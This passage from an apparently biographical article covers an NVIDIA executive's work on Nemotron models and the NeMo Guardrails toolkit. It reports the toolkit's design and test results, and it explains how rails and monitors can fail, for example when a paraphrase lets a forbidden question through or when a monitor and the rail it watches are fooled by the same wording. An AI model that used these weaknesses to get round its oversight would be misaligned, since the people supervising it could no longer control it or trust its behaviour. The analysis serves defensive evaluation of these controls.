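The family also includes models that NVIDIA did not train from scratch. Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from November 2026, is a version of Google's Gemma 4 for voice assistants and game characters. NVIDIA trained it further with NeMo-RL and NeMo-Gym, newer parts of the NeMo platform for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. It scored 85% on a test of conflicting instructions, compared with Gemma's 67%. It did best on 15 of 21 tests, but on one test of multi-step tool use it scored 55%, compared with 75% for a similar-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

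The next generation, Nemotron 4, is due to begin with a model called Super in early 2027. *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Mistral, Perplexity and Databricks among the companies developing the family with NVIDIA.

### Cohen's role and those of Catanzaro and Briski

Two other NVIDIA vice presidents have worked on Nemotron. Bryan Catanzaro, who co-wrote the cuDNN paper while at Baidu, leads applied deep learning research. Kari Briski is responsible for generative AI software. Martindale (2026), in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super*, gives Briski's title as vice president of generative AI software for enterprise, while IT之家 gives it as vice president of open models and software. Briski argued publicly for Nemotron 4 when it was announced, which suggests a role closer to products and customers than Cohen's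 or Catanzaro's.

The author lists give some idea of how Cohen's role changed. The list for Nemotron 3 Nano, a small model from 2025, comes from the references of *BoundaryEvo* (2026), a paper by another team.

| Work | Date | Cohen's place | Colleagues also named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jasper | April 2019 | 6th of 8 | Ginsburg, Kuchaiev |
| NeMo toolkit | September 2019 | Last of 14 | Kuchaiev (first), Ginsburg |
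| Nemotron-4 15B | February 2024 | 26th of 27 | Catanzaro (last), Kuchaiev |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 2025 | Alphabetical list | Catanzaro, Ginsburg, Briski |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | November 2026 | Alphabetical list | Catanzaro, Kuchaiev, Briski |

Oleksii Kuchaiev is Cohen's most frequent collaborator in these lists, from Jasper to Bolt. Patrice Castonguay, Cohen's co-inventor on the graph patent, also worked on the NeMo toolkit.

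The two 2019 papers are the best evidence of Cohen's own technical work after 2018, because their author lists are short. But Cohen is listed last on the NeMo paper, which suggests supervision as much as writing code. Cohen and Catanzaro are the last two names on the Nemotron-4 15B report, so it was probably a joint project of their two groups. The Bolt report is much weaker evidence of Cohen's own work, because it thanks more than 100 people in alphabetical order.

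Cohen's role in the NeMo platform and NIM appears to have been managerial. Gade introduced him as an engineering leader of NeMo who had helped turn AI research into products, including NIM. A very large part of the company worked on the 2026 Nemotron models, and the reports do not record which decisions were Cohen's, Catanzaro's or Briski's.

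## NeMo Guardrails and Cohen's public statements on AI safety

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit that sits between a user and a language model and applies rules, called rails, written by a developer. Cohen announced it for NVIDIA on 25 April 2023 and co-wrote the paper that describes it. He expressed most of his known opinions on AI safety when the toolkit launched or in a later interview about it.

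### The launch in April 2023

Cohen described three kinds of rail in *Right on Track*, the launch post on NVIDIA's blog. Topical rails keep a chatbot on its subject, so that a customer service assistant doesn't discuss the weather. Safety rails filter out unwanted language and check that information is accurate and comes from credible sources. Security rails let the application connect only to outside software that the developer knows to be safe.

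Cohen told TechCrunch, in an email quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Releases a Toolkit To Make Text-Generating AI 'Safer'*, that NVIDIA had worked on the underlying system for "many years" but realised only about a year before the launch that it suited models like ChatGPT. At a press briefing covered in AIwire's *Nvidia’s AI Safety Tool Protects Against Bot Hallucinations*, Cohen said the toolkit tracks who said what and what the conversation is about, and lets developers program the response.

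Cohen was more confident about the toolkit in some statements than in others. In SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023), he said that people find language models hard to use if they fear what the models might say, and added, "The guardrails system solves that problem." But in his own post he called good guardrails a hard problem that would need a lot more research, and he told TechCrunch that developers might make their rails too broad or too narrow. The test results NVIDIA published later that year fit his more cautious statements better.

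### From a message to a checked reply

Developers write rails in Colang, a language that mixes plain English with elements of the programming language Python. They first define canonical forms, which are short standard paraphrases of what a user might say. In an example from NVIDIA's technical post, "Hi", "Hello!" and "Hey there!" all belong to the form "express greeting". Developers then write flows, which set out what the bot should do after a given form.

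In the 2024 interview with Fiddler AI, Cohen gave the example of a bot that answers NVIDIA employees' questions about their benefits. If an employee asks which stock to buy for a 401(k), an American retirement savings account, the bot must not answer, because human resources staff may not answer that either. A developer could define a form called "ask for investment advice", list several typical questions under it, and write a flow in which the bot declines.

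Suppose an employee writes: "Half my 401(k) is in cash. Is NVIDIA stock a good bet?" With the design that Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, describe, the message would pass through five steps:

1. **Input check.** The toolkit sends the message to a language model and asks whether it would make a model break its rules. The answer is no, so the message continues.
2. **Paraphrase.** The toolkit searches the developer's stored examples for those closest in meaning to the message. It puts the closest ones in a prompt with their canonical forms, and the model writes the form for the new message: "ask for investment advice".
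3. **Next step.** This form matches the developer's flow, so the toolkit takes the next step from the flow, which is to decline. If no flow matched, the model would propose a step based on similar flows.
4. **Reply.** The model writes a polite refusal.
5. **Output check.** A language model judges whether the reply is legal, ethical and harmless. If so, the employee sees it. If not, the toolkit can replace it with a standard message.

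The developer's rule fully controls only the third step. If the model paraphrases the question as "ask about retirement benefits", the rule never applies and the bot may recommend a stock. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) similarly ties the toolkit's effectiveness to the search for similar examples in the second step. When the interviewer, Krishna Gade, compared the toolkit to a rules engine, Cohen called it "a fuzzy rules engine".

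### The 2023 evaluation

Traian Rebedea, Razvan Dinu, Makesh Sreedhar, Christopher Parisien and Cohen tested the toolkit with models that are long out of date, so their results are useful mainly as a record of how well the first version worked.

The tests of topical rails used two collections of messages sorted by topic, one of small talk and one of banking questions. The banking test had 231 messages on 77 topics. The table shows how often each model gave a message the right canonical form when the toolkit could use all the stored examples.

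| Model | Exact wording required | Similar wording accepted |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 77% | 82% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | 38% | 73% |
| falcon-7b-instruct | 70% | 76% |
| llama2-13b-chat (Meta) | 76% | Not reported |
| dolly-v2-3b | 32% | 62% |

gpt-3.5-turbo did badly on exact wording because it often phrased the form in its own way. The number of examples also mattered. With one stored example per topic, text-davinci-003 scored 50%, and with three it scored 65%. Even the best result left almost one message in five with the wrong form, although telling 77 banking topics apart is harder than spotting a single forbidden one.

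For the input and output checks, the team took 100 harmful and 100 helpful requests from datasets published by Anthropic. The harmful requests were the ones human raters had judged most successful at getting bad answers from language models.

| Set-up | Harmful requests blocked | Helpful requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 alone | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003 with input check | 87% | 3% |
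| text-davinci-003 with both checks | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo alone | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo with both checks | About 99% | 2% |

The checks made a large difference to the older model, which had little safety training. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they stopped about six more harmful requests out of 100 and wrongly blocked two helpful ones. The harmful requests came from a collection older than the toolkit, so nobody had written them to get past its rails, and the test is weak evidence about attackers who know the rails are there. According to a Financial Times report in the AI Incident Database, the security company Robust Intelligence tested the toolkit in 2023 and advised its clients to avoid it. NVIDIA then said it had fixed one cause of the problems, and Cohen called the software a "starting point".

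Two other rails deal with false statements. The fact-checking rail uses a model to check whether a reply follows from a given source text. The team tested it on questions paired with either correct answers or similar-looking false ones generated by text-davinci-003. The two OpenAI models tested were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The hallucination rail is for questions without a source text. It sends the model the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree, since invented details tend to change from one answer to the next. The test had only 20 questions, all with false premises, such as when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established. Without the rail, text-davinci-003 never pointed out the false premise; the rail caught 70% of its answers. gpt-3.5-turbo handled 65% of the questions correctly on its own and 95% with the rail.

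Rebedea and colleagues reported that steps two to four each need a separate call to the model, which made a reply about three times as slow and expensive as normal. They also advised developers to combine the toolkit with models that already have safety training rather than rely on it alone, especially for safety.

### The toolkit in 2026

The first version of NeMo Guardrails worked mostly by giving instructions to general-purpose language models. NVIDIA now supplies specialised Nemotron models to check for harmful content, forbidden topics and attempts to get round a model's rules. The toolkit can also look for personal data and check answers against retrieved documents, and it works with multi-agent systems. Developers can get it as open-source code or as a microservice, which Cohen had described as unfinished in 2024.

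The toolkit can also run several rails at the same time. NVIDIA reports that five rails together add about half a second of delay and improve compliance with a company's policies. It gives the increase in compliance as a factor of 1.4 in one place and 1.5 in another. The number of remaining violations cannot be worked out from either figure without the starting compliance rate. A factor of 1.5 could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, or from 40% to 60%.

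### Cohen's views in the 2024 interview

Fiddler AI sells monitoring software that connects to NeMo Guardrails, so both sides of the interview had a commercial reason to say that companies need rails and monitoring. Even so, Cohen's answers were more detailed than his launch statements, and in some he pointed out the limits of NVIDIA's product.

Cohen said chatbots had changed how computer systems can be attacked. Programs normally communicate through an application programming interface (API), which accepts requests in a fixed format. A traditional security flaw lets someone use an API in a way its developer did not intend. A chatbot turns what the user says into API requests, so an attacker can now try to persuade the chatbot, as customers have done to get discounts that a company never meant to offer.

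Cohen did not expect NVIDIA to solve this problem, any more than one company could solve computer security. NeMo Guardrails was meant to coordinate methods that other people develop, and he recommended using it with Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting unsafe messages. He also said the toolkit does not do the logging and monitoring that a company needs. This was accurate, though it also suited his host's interests.

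Cohen described a trade-off between control and intelligence. A developer who writes every line of a scripted bot knows it will never say anything else, but such bots often can't help the customer. An open-ended model can do homework or answer a complaint with a sonnet, but it is much harder to constrain. Rails are meant to keep most of the intelligence while limiting what the model does with it.

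Gade asked who would be liable when an AI system does harm: the model's developer, the company that deploys it or the supplier of the guardrails. Cohen replied that companies are responsible for the behaviour of their "digital employees" as well as their human ones. His reply covers the company that deploys the system but leaves open whether a supplier such as NVIDIA would share the liability.

An audience member asked whether AI agents would run critical sectors without people in the next five to ten years. Cohen called this mainly a policy question, but said it would be dangerous to keep automating more of the world in ways that people understand less and less. Over roughly five years, he expected AI to take over routine work such as checking expense claims, with people supervising. He found it hard to imagine a responsible company letting AI carry out some critical functions unsupervised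 "anytime soon".

Cohen said companies would keep people in charge until they were "really confident" in the technology, but admitted that he didn't know what that meant. He did not say what would make it safe to reduce supervision. He gave the example of his spam filter, which he checks less and less because he has come to trust it. That is reasonable for email, where a mistake does little harm, but it also shows how oversight can fade without anyone deciding to end it.

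### Are AI workers like employees?

Cohen was optimistic mainly because he thought AI workers were similar enough to human staff for companies to control them in the same way. Companies manage to make employees follow policy, he argued, and he did not see "any reason why the AI version of that is any less tractable".

The claim about employees is plausible if it means that companies keep violations to a tolerable level. Cohen mentioned training manuals, courses on codes of conduct, and call centres where supervisors listen to recorded calls. He said chief executives do not lie awake worrying that staff will ignore instructions. But he gave no figures, and the methods he listed show that compliance takes constant effort. Companies can also discipline or dismiss staff, and the law can punish serious misconduct, but these threats have no obvious equivalent for a language model.

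Cohen's comparison between employees and AI workers is the weakest part of his argument. No published criticism directly addressing the analogy has come to light, but his own paper contains a strong objection to it. Rebedea and colleagues wrote that users can easily lead language models off topic, that the models make up facts, and that attackers can manipulate them into harmful answers. A new employee who has read the refund policy will usually notice when a customer is trying to get around it. A model may not, and if it runs in thousands of conversations at once, the same trick may work in all of them. Cohen said in the interview that plausible but invented answers are "just kind of inherent" in how language models work.

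Going by his remarks on monitoring, the comparison with employees holds even if AI workers are unreliable, as long as companies find and correct their mistakes. Employees make mistakes too, which is why call centres record calls. For the benefits bot, Cohen suggested tracking how many people ask forbidden questions, how often the bot answers them, and whether either number suddenly rises. Software can check every conversation, which a supervisor listening to calls cannot do.

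This reply works best when mistakes are independent and easy to undo. Suppose employees ask the benefits bot for investment advice 500 times a month and the rail misses 2% of these questions, so ten bad answers get through. A monitor that catches 90% of them would miss only one. But if the monitor uses a similar model, the wording that got past the rail may also get past the monitor, and it could miss all ten. Even a perfect monitor might report the problem only after an employee has bought the stock. A wrongly rejected expense claim is easier to undo, because it can be reversed on appeal.

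The conclusion that AI workers are no harder to control is therefore too strong. The argument is convincing for AI in narrow jobs where a company can check the work and reverse mistakes, but less so for systems of several agents. One reason, which Cohen gave, is that as agents pass more varied requests to each other, it becomes harder to test whether the system is behaving correctly. He proposed monitoring the messages between agents as well. For example, if an agent's only job is to tell the time, a question about the weather from another agent should trigger an alert.

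### The Seoul speech of November 2026

In his Seoul keynote, Cohen spoke mostly about developing models and making them cheaper to run. 권 reported that Naver Cloud, part of the South Korean internet company Naver, had joined the group developing Nemotron with NVIDIA. Members share training data, tasks and practice environments for reinforcement learning. Naver Cloud combines Nemotron's training methods with Korean and company data to improve its own model, HyperCLOVA X. Cohen said the result would better suit Korea's language, culture and industries.

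Cohen also argued that efficiency directly affects a model's intelligence, because a model that produces more tokens in the same time can do more reasoning before it answers. If a customer will wait ten seconds, a model that produces 100 tokens per second can use 1,000 tokens, and one that is twice as fast can use 2,000. This helps only when the extra reasoning improves the answer. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells faster hardware.

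Cohen also presented Switchyard, a system that saves money by sending difficult tasks to stronger models and simple ones to cheaper models. In an internal NVIDIA test, it reduced costs while keeping the task success rate at 80%, though someone still has to identify the one task in five that fails. Kwon does not report the size of the saving or what the tasks were, but the savings could be large. If 70 of every 100 tasks went to a model that cost a tenth as much, the total cost would fall by 63%.

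Cohen also warned that limits on what each agent may do can fail when several agents work together. NVIDIA's proposed answer is OpenShell, which controls agents' access to files and networks and records what they do. It goes beyond the original guardrails, which mainly dealt with what a chatbot said. Delgado (2026) announced in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access to Open Source* that OpenShell was coming to agent products from Perplexity and ServiceNow.

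### Regulation, catastrophic risk and the pace of development

Cohen's only known statement on regulation dates from the 2023 launch. Nellis (2023), in *Nvidia releases software tools to help chatbots watch their language*, reported that NVIDIA wanted to give developers a way to put safety standards into code if industry or lawmakers agreed on any. Cohen said it was difficult to discuss standards without a way to implement them. This point about tools doesn't show whether he wanted new laws or what he thought they should require.

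The launch coverage, the 2024 interview and the report of the Seoul speech contain no statement by Cohen on catastrophic risk or on how fast AI development should go. AIwire's launch article mentioned the 2023 open letter calling for a halt to giant AI experiments but did not quote him on it. These sources cover only a few public appearances, so he may have addressed the subject elsewhere.

NVIDIA has taken public positions on some of these questions through people other than Cohen. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, spoke for the company at a US Senate hearing on AI legislation (Dally, 2023, *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA*). NVIDIA has also published a framework for assessing the risks of its most advanced models, which requires an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee, to approve the riskiest ones. Cohen wrote neither document,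 so they are not evidence of his own views.
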